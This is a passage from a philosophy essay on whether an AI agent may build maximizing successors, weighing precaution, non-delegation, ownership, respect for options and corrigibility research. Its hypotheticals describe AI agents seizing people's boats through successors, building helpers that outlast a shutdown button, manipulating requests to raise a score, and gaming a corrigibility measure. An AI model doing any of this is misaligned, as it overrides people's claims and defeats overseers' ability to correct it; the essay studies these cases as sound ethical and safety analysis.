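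Kagan had considered and rejected a similar argument, that Amanda may keep her arm because crushing it without her own consent would be wrong. Muñoz agrees that this argument fails, because it makes the sacrifice wrong for anyone who declines it, whereas saving Bert is permissible whatever Amanda decides. In Muñoz's version, the right lets Amanda defend her decision not to make the sacrifice, but gives her no reason against making it.

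A right that disappears whenever its holder acts against it may seem unable to justify anything. If a bomb guarding treasure switched itself off whenever you approached, its presence wouldn't justify leaving the treasure there. Muñoz replies that a bomb matters only because it might explode, while a right matters in itself. As Muñoz acknowledges, consequentialists who care about rights only because violations are bad outcomes can't give this reply.

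If the theory is correct, Nora may refuse to work because her body is hers, and for the same reason nobody may force her to. Of the arguments considered here, this one most directly supports a claim against interference. But it covers only options that come from rights like Nora's right over her body. The relief agent's option to stop at 50 comes from a threshold, which gives nobody a right over anything. A satisficing theory would therefore need a separate argument for the claim against interference.

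The argument also doesn't depend on whether the relief agent has options of its own. Nora's right binds everyone, including agents that have to do as much good as they can without violating rights. She can even keep that right after losing her option. Muñoz imagines someone who has promised to give Frieda blood if she needs a transfusion during surgery. If she does, he has to give it, though he still has rights over his body. He may then have no option to refuse, but it doesn't follow that the hospital may take the blood by force.

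The relief agent can't avoid Nora's claim by saying that building the successor falls within its own option. *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* discusses an example by Dale Dorsey in which you can beat up a stranger, Roy, take his money, and use it either to buy a car or to save ten lives. You may spend your own money on a car instead of on charity, but this doesn't let you beat Roy up for one. But Dorsey thinks you may beat him up to save the ten lives. Muñoz similarly accepts that you must donate a kidney if it would save a thousand people. If claims give way when enough is at stake, they won't forbid every maximizer. The relief agent could appeal to the aid its successor would deliver instead of to its own option.

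### Promoting options and respecting them

If valuing other people's options means promoting as many of them as possible, the relief agent has something new to maximize. Suppose thirty off-duty workers will have to return to the town's pumps tonight unless an off-duty engineer gives up her evening to repair a valve. A successor that maximizes the number of free evenings will force the engineer to work, because that takes one evening and saves thirty. If building this successor would protect more free evenings than anything else the agent could do, the agent must build it, so the ground would require a maximizer. The ground would also fail the options test, since the agent couldn't idle while there was another free evening to save.

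The alternative is a constraint against releasing anything that overrides people's options. It forbids the relief agent from building the successor that conscripts the engineer, no matter how many evenings that would save. Like non-delegation, it leaves the agent free to stay at home. It also depends on non-delegation, because Nora's claim by itself forbids the agent only from locking her in, not from building something that will.

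The arguments for autonomy differ in how well they support this constraint. One view Pummer describes bases autonomy on the value of choosing between alternatives when morality requires neither. If such choice is valuable, it is natural to want more of it, which leads back to promoting it. Pummer also worries that the view resembles wishful thinking, since morality might not leave us free even if it would be good if it did. A related view treats autonomy as part of a status that persons have unconditionally. This view fits the constraint better, because thirty people's status doesn't add up to a reason to disregard the engineer's. Muñoz's theory of rights also fits better.

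### Using freedom to end freedom

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a contract by which a person sells himself into slavery should be void, because the principle of freedom can't require that he "should be free not to be free". On his account, we let people make their own choices out of respect for their liberty. Someone who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act, so that reason doesn't apply to the sale.

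An agent that uses its option to build something that ends options seems to be in a similar position. If we let the agent do less than the best because we value people's freedom to choose, that reason hardly justifies letting it build a machine that takes this freedom away. But the comparison doesn't fully support the ban, because Mill's argument shows only that one reason for permitting an act no longer applies, and the act may still be permissible for another reason. The relief agent in the flood case has such a reason, since building the successor delivers the most aid.

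Mill's slave also gives up only his own freedom. Nora never agreed to lose hers, so we can object on her behalf without asking whether freedom includes the freedom to give it up. The comparison is closer when an agent turns itself into a maximizer. Even then, the agent may keep its moral permission to do less than the best and never use it. A person who resolves to do as much good as she can every day also stops using that permission, and nobody thinks she has sold herself into slavery, partly because she can change her mind. A pill that made her resolution permanent would be more troubling.

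Mill's remedy fits this concern with permanence, because if the contract is void, the man may work for his master as long as he likes and leave whenever he wants. A similar rule for successors would require that people can always take back the power they have given one. If nobody can switch a successor off, the rule has to apply before anyone builds it, because declaring its authority void afterwards would not remove it. This would support a ban on irrevocable successors rather than on maximizers in particular, since a satisficer can be just as hard to remove. Bentham's Bulldog compares giving AIs control to handing power to elected representatives, but the comparison is reassuring only if people can vote the AIs out.

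### A maximizer that takes no for an answer

Step 2 assumes that a maximizer will correct any lesser choice when doing so yields a net gain. Its designers could try to prevent this by including respect for choice among its aims. Suppose the successor deducts 3 points whenever anyone overrules a person's choice. Locking Nora in would gain 2 points and lose 3, so it would let her go home. But it would still lock in a surgeon if that gained 10 points before the deduction. It would also lock Nora in if this stopped her manager from locking in two of her colleagues, because it would lose 3 points and save 6. Because the successor treats people's choices as something to promote, raising the deduction gives it even more reason to overrule one person to protect several others.

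A constraint works better. If Nora has a claim against interference, the constrained maximizer may not lock her in, because its maker may not. It may ask her to stay, but if she says no, it has to manage without her, even though it counts her evening as a loss. Protecting other people's freedom is therefore a reason to forbid the unconstrained satisficer, which overrules boat owners, but not the constrained maximizer.

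The ban's defenders may answer that a constrained maximizer can end people's options without violating any claim. Suppose it hires every nurse in town except Nora to work at a distant clinic. If Nora then goes home, a patient will die, so she probably has to stay. She has lost the option of leaving because it depended on someone else being able to take over. A satisficer could also hire the nurses away, but it would have no need to once it had delivered enough aid, whereas a maximizer has a reason to do so whenever it adds to the total.

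The two do differ in this way, but that doesn't justify forbidding all maximizers. If it is wrong to arrange other people's circumstances so that they lose their options, the designers can add a constraint against doing so, and the maximizer will obey that too. If the worry is that nobody can list every way of doing this in advance, it is a precautionary worry about gaps in the constraints.

People can also lose control to AI systems that don't maximize. In a scenario called *gradual disempowerment*, AIs take over more and more institutions while humans' share of resources slowly shrinks. Bentham's Bulldog fears this outcome if the AIs are amoral profit-maximizers, but would welcome a similar process with morally scrupulous AIs. Giving digital minds political rights is one way this could happen, since they could eventually be numerous enough to make nearly all decisions. If 10 billion humans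 shared an electorate with a trillion digital minds, humans would have about 1% of the vote, even if every digital mind was a satisficer.

Being outvoted also doesn't necessarily take away a person's freedom to do less than the best. Nora's side could lose every vote, and she could still go home after her shift unless the majority forbade it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which current human values govern the nearby region of space, while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. Maximizers could then run most of the universe and people could still take their evenings off, as long as the maximizers stayed in the distant regions.

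## Do the grounds together pick out maximizing successors?

Precaution, non-delegation, ownership and the protection of other people's options are each reasons against building some successors. To support the ban, they have to be reasons against building *maximizing* successors in particular. "Maximizing successors" therefore has to be a category that a principle can apply to, and both words are harder to define than they look.

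### What counts as a maximizer

Suppose a café customer chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. No ranking of the drinks fits these choices, because tea would have to rank above itself. But we can score each choice together with its menu, giving 1 to the three choices the customer makes, such as tea from a menu of tea and coffee, and 0 to all others. The customer then always gets the highest available score. We can do the same for a relief agent that settles for doing the work itself, by giving that act 1 and all others 0. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that even an "agent" that does nothing at all maximizes some function. If fitting a function were enough to make a successor a maximizer, the ban would forbid every successor.

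SatisfIA's stricter definition avoids this, because the agent must already have the function and search for the act that scores highest on it. But under this definition a maximizer *always* chooses the best act, and finding that act is often too much work for any computer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Camara that, for a large class of functions, agents can only approximate it. Even a powerful successor would therefore probably miss the best act now and then, so the ban wouldn't apply to that successor.

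A standard model of imperfect choice, which researchers mostly use for human decisions, shows how little this matters. In the model, the probability of an act is proportional to

exp(β × expected value)

where β measures how strongly the agent favours better acts. Take the relief agent's three acts, worth 30, 60 and 100. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random and builds the boat-seizing successor a third of the time. If β is 0.02, it builds 59% of the time, and if β is 0.1, it builds 98% of the time. Strictly speaking, even this last agent isn't a maximizer, but nobody who feared a maximizer would feel much safer with it.

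The definition also covers harmless programs. Suppose the relief agent builds an autopilot that finds the fastest route through the flooded streets, steers a boat along it and switches itself off. The autopilot may maximize speed perfectly, yet hardly anyone would want a moral principle against building it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such systems local in scope, because their goals concern one task and give them no reason to keep running afterwards. Similarly, the essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* locates the problem of alien motivations in AIs that have long-term aims and pursue them "extremely hard".

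Giving a system small tasks doesn't guarantee that its aims are small. A dispatcher program might earn 5 points for meeting a request for blankets and 1 point for meeting a request for medicine. If it maximizes its points on each request separately, it delivers what people ask for, but if it maximizes its total for the week, it has a reason to talk people into asking for blankets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as an incentive to manipulate the context.

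The ban's defenders therefore need a narrower notion of a maximizer. They could plausibly define one as an agent that searches hard for the best plan, considers effects across much of the world and far into the future, and never rejects a plan because of how the plan treats people. The original successor in the flood case searches hard and ignores the owners' claims, though its aims are fairly limited if it stops when the water goes down. The autopilot searches hard, but its aims are very limited. The constrained maximizer searches just as hard as the original successor but leaves people's boats alone.

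The notion is vague because strength of search and breadth of aims are matters of degree, but that doesn't make a principle about it arbitrary. Driving gets more dangerous as speed increases, so there is a good reason to have a speed limit, even though no fact about roads makes 50 the right limit instead of 52. A limit that applied only to red cars would be arbitrary, even though we can usually tell which cars are red. A rule is arbitrary if the reason for it doesn't depend on the feature it mentions. Precaution depends on all three features of the narrower notion, because a successor is more dangerous if it searches harder, affects more of the world or ignores constraints. The other three grounds depend mainly on whether it ignores constraints.

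### What counts as a successor

Armstrong (2015), in *The subagent problem is really hard*, asks what an AI has to create before we should say that it has created another agent. His candidates include a company, a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate, an employee, a person the AI has seduced, and an idea that spreads through the population and turns everyone into its agents.

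The best definition Armstrong has found is that such agents react to events and plan. If a meteor is heading for Earth, they will divert it, whereas a mere machine will carry on as before. But an AI could get around a rule based on this definition by designing helpers that don't react in the way the rule describes. This is a serious problem for an engineer who has to write the rule in code, but less serious for a moral principle. The prohibition of theft isn't arbitrary just because thieves look for gaps in the definition of theft.

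Uncertainty about who created what is a deeper problem. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, imagines an AI agent that runs a car factory until people press a button to stop it from making petrol cars. The button does little if the agent has helpers that keep going, so its designers might penalize it for any unstoppable helper it originally created. They would then have to define "originally created" and "stopped". Suppose the agent has started and subsidized a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines for its cars. When people press the button, the agent will probably end the subsidy. Holtman asks whether it may also disband the club, and whether it must stop the members if they want to start another club with their own money.

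The grounds for the ban can help here, because we can often work out how to apply a rule from the reason for it. Non-delegation applies while the club builds engines for the agent, but not once the members build them for themselves. Ownership depends on whether the agent selected the members' dispositions, and it didn't, since they already liked building engines. Precaution applies to any dangerous engine, whoever founded the club. The ground that protects other people's options even counts against disbanding the club, because the members may spend their evenings as they like.

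The grounds also differ on the spread of an idea. Suppose the relief agent puts up posters that read "Every boat is a lifeboat", and people all over town begin to take their neighbours' boats. If the agent expected this, precaution counts against the posters as much as it would against a machine that took the same boats. Non-delegation doesn't apply, because the people who take the boats aren't acting for the agent. Under ownership, the agent is partly responsible, since it tried to change what people wanted but left them free to ignore the posters.

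Each ground gives "successor" a reasonably clear and well-motivated meaning, but the meanings differ. Defenders of the ban who appeal to all four grounds therefore can't assume that the grounds support a rule about the same things.

### What each ground forbids

The next table applies the grounds to the flood case and its three variants. It assumes that the constraint against seizing boats holds even with this much aid at stake, and that people have claims against interference as well as options.

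| Ground | Original successor | Constrained maximizer | Unconstrained satisficer | Published design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Conditional: depends on the chance of a disaster | Conditional: its constraints may have gaps | Conditional: it may cause a disaster before it stops | Conditional: the risk grows with the number of builders |
| Non-delegation | Forbidden: it takes boats for its maker | Permitted: it does only what its maker may do | Forbidden: it takes boats for its maker | Permitted: it acts for whoever builds it |
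| Ownership | Forbidden: the seizures count as its maker's own | Permitted: its maker owns the aid and no seizures | Forbidden: the seizures count as its maker's own | Conditional: depends on what the builders know |
| Other people's options | Forbidden: it overrules the boat owners | Permitted: it accepts a refusal | Forbidden: it overrules the boat owners | Conditional: depends on whether publishing counts as releasing it |

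No row of the table matches the ban, which forbids both maximizers and permits the unconstrained satisficer. Non-delegation, ownership and the protection of options all forbid the original successor, as the ban does, but they permit the constrained maximizer and forbid the unconstrained satisficer. Precaution can match the ban only if the constrained maximizer is more likely to cause a disaster than the unconstrained satisficer, or would cause a worse one.

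The last three rows all depend on the boat owners' claim to their boats, so their agreement is also less impressive than it looks. Suppose a law makes every boat in town public property during a flood, and the owners accepted this when they bought their boats. The relief agent would then be allowed to take the boats itself, and so to build something that takes them. It would do nothing wrong even if the successor's seizures counted as its own, and the successor would not violate any claim of the owners. All three grounds would permit the original maximizer, and only precaution could still count against it.

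We can test whether any of the grounds counts against maximizing as such by changing only a successor's rule of choice. For example, we can compare the constrained maximizer with a constrained satisficer that stops once it has delivered aid worth 70. Neither takes a boat or overrules anyone, so non-delegation, ownership and the protection of options permit both.

Precaution may distinguish between the two successors if their constraints are badly worded. Suppose both may use abandoned boats, and their instructions count a boat as abandoned if its owner doesn't answer the radio within a minute. Ten plans comply with the instructions. Eight of them deliver at least 70 units of aid, and the one that delivers the most takes the boats of people who are slow to answer. The maximizer will choose that plan. A satisficer that picks at random among the eight adequate plans has a one in eight chance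 of choosing it. But if only that plan meets the satisficer's threshold, the satisficer will choose it too.

Precaution gives us a reason to worry more about the maximizer because an intense search is likely to find gaps in the constraints. But an ambitious satisficer can search just as intensely, and if there are no gaps, the reason disappears. On precautionary grounds, maximizing matters only as a sign of risk, much as youth does to an insurer who may charge young drivers more because they have more accidents.

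### An unconnected heap

The defenders might reply that a rule can rest on several reasons, none of which refers to what the rule forbids. Critics have long made a complaint about W. D. Ross that could also be made against this reply. Ross held that there are several basic duties, each of which counts for or against an act but can give way to a weightier one. Critics call this a "heap of unconnected duties". They say that if nothing explains why a duty is on the list, people who disagree about it can only appeal to their intuitions.

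McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, replies that Ross explains many familiar duties with a few general ones, as every moral theorist tries to do. Ross starts with seven and argues that two of them, justice and self-improvement, are parts of the duty to do good. That leaves doing good, not harming others, keeping promises, showing gratitude and making amends. McNaughton answers the complaint that these five are unconnected by saying that Euclid's geometry also starts from five separate axioms, and it is a system because the axioms together cover the subject.

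People give reasons for revising Ross's list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, Phillips thinks Ross should drop the duty not to harm others, because it is the only one of the five that doesn't involve promoting something good. One could also add a basic duty to tell the truth, on the ground that a lie bypasses another person's will even when it benefits them.

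Ross's account of lying is the best model for the ban. He thinks the duty not to lie comes from two basic duties, because a lie usually harms somebody and usually breaks an implicit promise. People who talk to each other undertake to say what they think. Someone who lies habitually has withdrawn from that undertaking, so the duty to be truthful with her is weaker. McNaughton adds the example of Cheat, a card game he plays with his children in which the players have to lie. Lying in the game breaks no promise and arguably harms nobody, so nothing counts against it. An ordinary lie can still be wrong because it is a lie, since the speaker breaks the promise by lying.

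This helps the ban's defenders. Lying isn't a basic wrong on Ross's theory, but a rule against it is still respectable. Likewise, it may not matter that none of the grounds counts against maximizing as such. If the relief agent endangers the town by building a maximizer, we can say that the act is wrong because the successor maximizes. The constrained maximizer would then be like a lie told in a game of Cheat. If it is also safe, none of the usual reasons applies to it, and we can treat it as an exception.

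But the comparison works only if the rule and its reasons usually apply to the same cases. Suppose someone derived a rule against false statements in writing from Ross's two reasons against lying. It would forbid novels and permit spoken perjury. The reasons would be sound, and the rule would prevent some fraud, but it would be a poor summary of them. The ban has the same fault. It forbids the constrained maximizer, although three of the four grounds don't apply to it, and permits the unconstrained satisficer, although the same three do. An exception for constrained maximizers wouldn't help the boat owners who lose their boats to an unconstrained satisficer.

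#### Adding up the reasons

The ban's defenders can make a better argument from Ross. According to McNaughton, separate duties carry separate weight, so a duty can decide a case even if it isn't the heaviest. Several weak reasons might therefore forbid an act that no single reason forbids. The constrained maximizer delivers 90 units of aid, 30 more than the relief agent can deliver by itself. Suppose the risk of gaps in the maximizer's constraints counts for 20 against building it, and the risk that it will leave people with fewer options counts for 15. Neither risk alone outweighs the 30 extra units, but together they count for 35, which is enough to forbid building it.

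This is a real possibility, so we can't reject the ban by showing that each ground fails alone. But its defenders must not count the same reason twice. The threat to people's options comes mainly from gaps in the constraints, so if the 20 already includes those gaps, the total is less than 35. Weighing reasons this way also gives a verdict on only one successor at a time. If the extra aid were worth 40 instead of 30, the agent should build the successor.

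McNaughton considers three ways to give Ross's duties more unity without reducing them to one. The first is to sort them into categories, such as duties that arise from my own past acts and duties that arise from other people's. McNaughton thinks this explains little, because a duty's category gives nobody a reason to perform it. The second is to base every duty on a relation between people, such as promiser and promisee. Beneficence doesn't fit, since I may have a duty to help people with whom I have no personal relation. Among the grounds for the ban, non-delegation and ownership concern an agent's relation to what it makes, and the protection of options depends on non-delegation to apply to the maker. But precaution needs no such relation, because a dangerous machine is equally dangerous whoever made it.

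The third way is to derive the duties from a common test, as Kant did by asking whether everyone could act on the same principle. If everyone built machines to do whatever they were forbidden to do themselves, constraints would protect nobody, so that policy fails the test. But if everyone built maximizers that kept to their makers' constraints, the constraints would protect people as well as before. The test unifies some of the grounds, but it supports a rule against building successors that break their makers' constraints, not a ban on maximizers.

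Some philosophers try to justify every duty by one basic principle. Brand-Ballard (2007), in *Why One Basic Principle?*, discusses Brad Hooker's attempt to do this with rule consequentialism, which judges rules by the results of adopting them. Pluralists suspect that philosophers make such attempts because they like simplicity too much, and Stratton-Lake, in *Recalcitrant Pluralism*, argues that duties of Ross's kind are hard to unify plausibly under a single consequentialist principle. Hooker's approach would replace the four partial grounds for the ban with one test. The ban could pass only if people would do better with it than with a rule that follows the four grounds more closely.

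### A simple core or a set of rules

AI researchers disagree in a similar way about *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues described it with a list of requirements, one of which is that an agent's successors must also obey the shutdown command. If the requirements had no common core, each might just address a problem that somebody happened to notice.

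Such lists can leave things out. In Holtman's car factory, the agent is supposed to switch to making electric cars once people press the button. In one simulation, a fault will disable the electric production line after the button press, and the agent could prevent this beforehand by giving up one petrol car. An agent that Holtman designed to accept the button doesn't prevent the fault, because it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. So Holtman adds a requirement that the agent maintain whatever it will need after the press. Holtman also mentions later work on an agent that provably meets every requirement on the longer list and is still less corrigible than we would like. It is hard to know when the list is complete without an account of what it is for.

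Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests what such an account might look like. Yudkowsky wants an agent to see itself as its programmers see it, as incomplete and possibly full of errors, and to welcome the outside force trying to correct it. If a plan seemed extraordinarily good, the agent would suspect a mistake in its calculations and ask before acting on it. He thinks this attitude may have a compact core that doesn't depend on the details of human values. The core would be the same if aliens were building an AI, or if an AI were building another AI.

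The last case is the relief agent, which has a reason to make its successor correctable because it may have made mistakes in designing it. This reason applies to a satisficing successor as much as to a maximizing one. A simple core of this kind would explain a rule about whether people can correct successors, rather than whether they maximize.

Even if there is a core, Yudkowsky wouldn't rely on it alone, because an AI might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people and then apply the same principle in unforeseen ways once it surpassed them. He thinks it would be unwise to do without particular safeguards, such as a reliable suspend button, and that the core might serve as a second line of defence.

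Max Harms defends the opposite priority. *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) says that corrigibility used to seem like "a grab-bag of properties" but now seems to be a single one, which produces obedience, caution, transparency and willingness to shut down. Harms argues that developers should train an AI with this property as its only target. If corrigibility is one goal among several, the other goals may give the AI a reason to resist correction. As the podcast host Robert Wiblin describes it, developers would reward the AI for behaviour such as being willing to shut itself down or surrender power. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies the proposal to large general-purpose models, whose overriding aim would be to help designated people guide, correct and control them.

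Harms also proposed a mathematical measure of corrigibility but later reported that it had "failed catastrophically". The measure subtracted one hypothetical outcome from another, so an agent could raise its score by making the subtracted outcome terrible. This illustrates the precautionary worry about maximizing a faulty measure, even when the measure is meant to capture deference to people.

The failure of one formula suggests that we may still need a list of rules for corrigibility, even if one idea unifies them. It doesn't prove that corrigibility has no core, just as a bad definition of justice doesn't prove that there is no such thing as justice. The ban could belong on the list as an extra safeguard. It would then be no more arbitrary than a suspend button, but its defenders would have to show that it adds protection the other rules don't.

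### A narrower rule

The table suggests replacing the ban with a rule that fits the grounds more closely: an agent must not build a successor without the constraints that bind the agent itself. This rule forbids the two successors that seize boats but permits the constrained maximizer, so the relief agent can use that successor to deliver 90 units of aid without seizing boats, instead of the 60 it can deliver by itself.

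The new rule doesn't mention maximizing, so we can apply it without deciding whether an agent that picks the best act 98% of the time is a maximizer. It still mentions successors, but non-delegation lets us define a successor as whatever the agent builds to act for it. Cases such as the hobby club remain borderline, for the same reason that it is sometimes unclear whether a person is acting for someone else.

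The narrower rule also covers a case that the ban misses. The relief agent could build a satisficer that ignores the ban, and that satisficer could then build the boat-seizing maximizer. The relief agent would still have obeyed the ban, because it created no maximizer itself. The narrower rule is one of the relief agent's own constraints, so its successor must follow it too, as must anything the successor builds. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues' requirement about the shutdown command also has to pass to successors, because otherwise an obedient helper could build a disobedient one.

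As worded, the rule forbids too much. A thermostat is free of the constraint against seizing boats only because it can't seize anything, and an agent should be allowed to build one. Some constraints, like the rule against flying a plane without a licence, also allow delegation, and these shouldn't pass to a successor. A better version would forbid an agent to build anything that will treat people in ways they have a claim not to be treated by the agent or by what it builds. Neither change is ad hoc, because both follow from the reason for the rule, which is that constraints protect other people.

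The rule also permits too much if the main concern is danger. A maximizer with a faulty measure may obey all its maker's constraints and still burn the hospital's fuel, if none of them covers fuel. An agent with no constraints could build anything, because the rule gives it nothing to pass on. Armstrong's original satisficer is such an agent, since it has only a threshold. The rule doesn't cover an agent that publishes a dangerous design without building it, so we would need a separate rule about enabling harm.

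The rule's effect on maximizers depends on why their maker doesn't maximize. In the flood case, the relief agent *need not* maximize. That is a permission, not a constraint, so the agent may build a successor that lacks it. But suppose the relief organization distrusts the aid scale and decides that its agent *must not* maximize it, because anything that did so would endanger whatever the scale leaves out. This constraint protects the townspeople, and the danger would be the same if a successor did the maximizing. Under the narrower rule, this agent may build neither the original successor nor the constrained maximizer, even though the constrained maximizer would leave every boat at its mooring.
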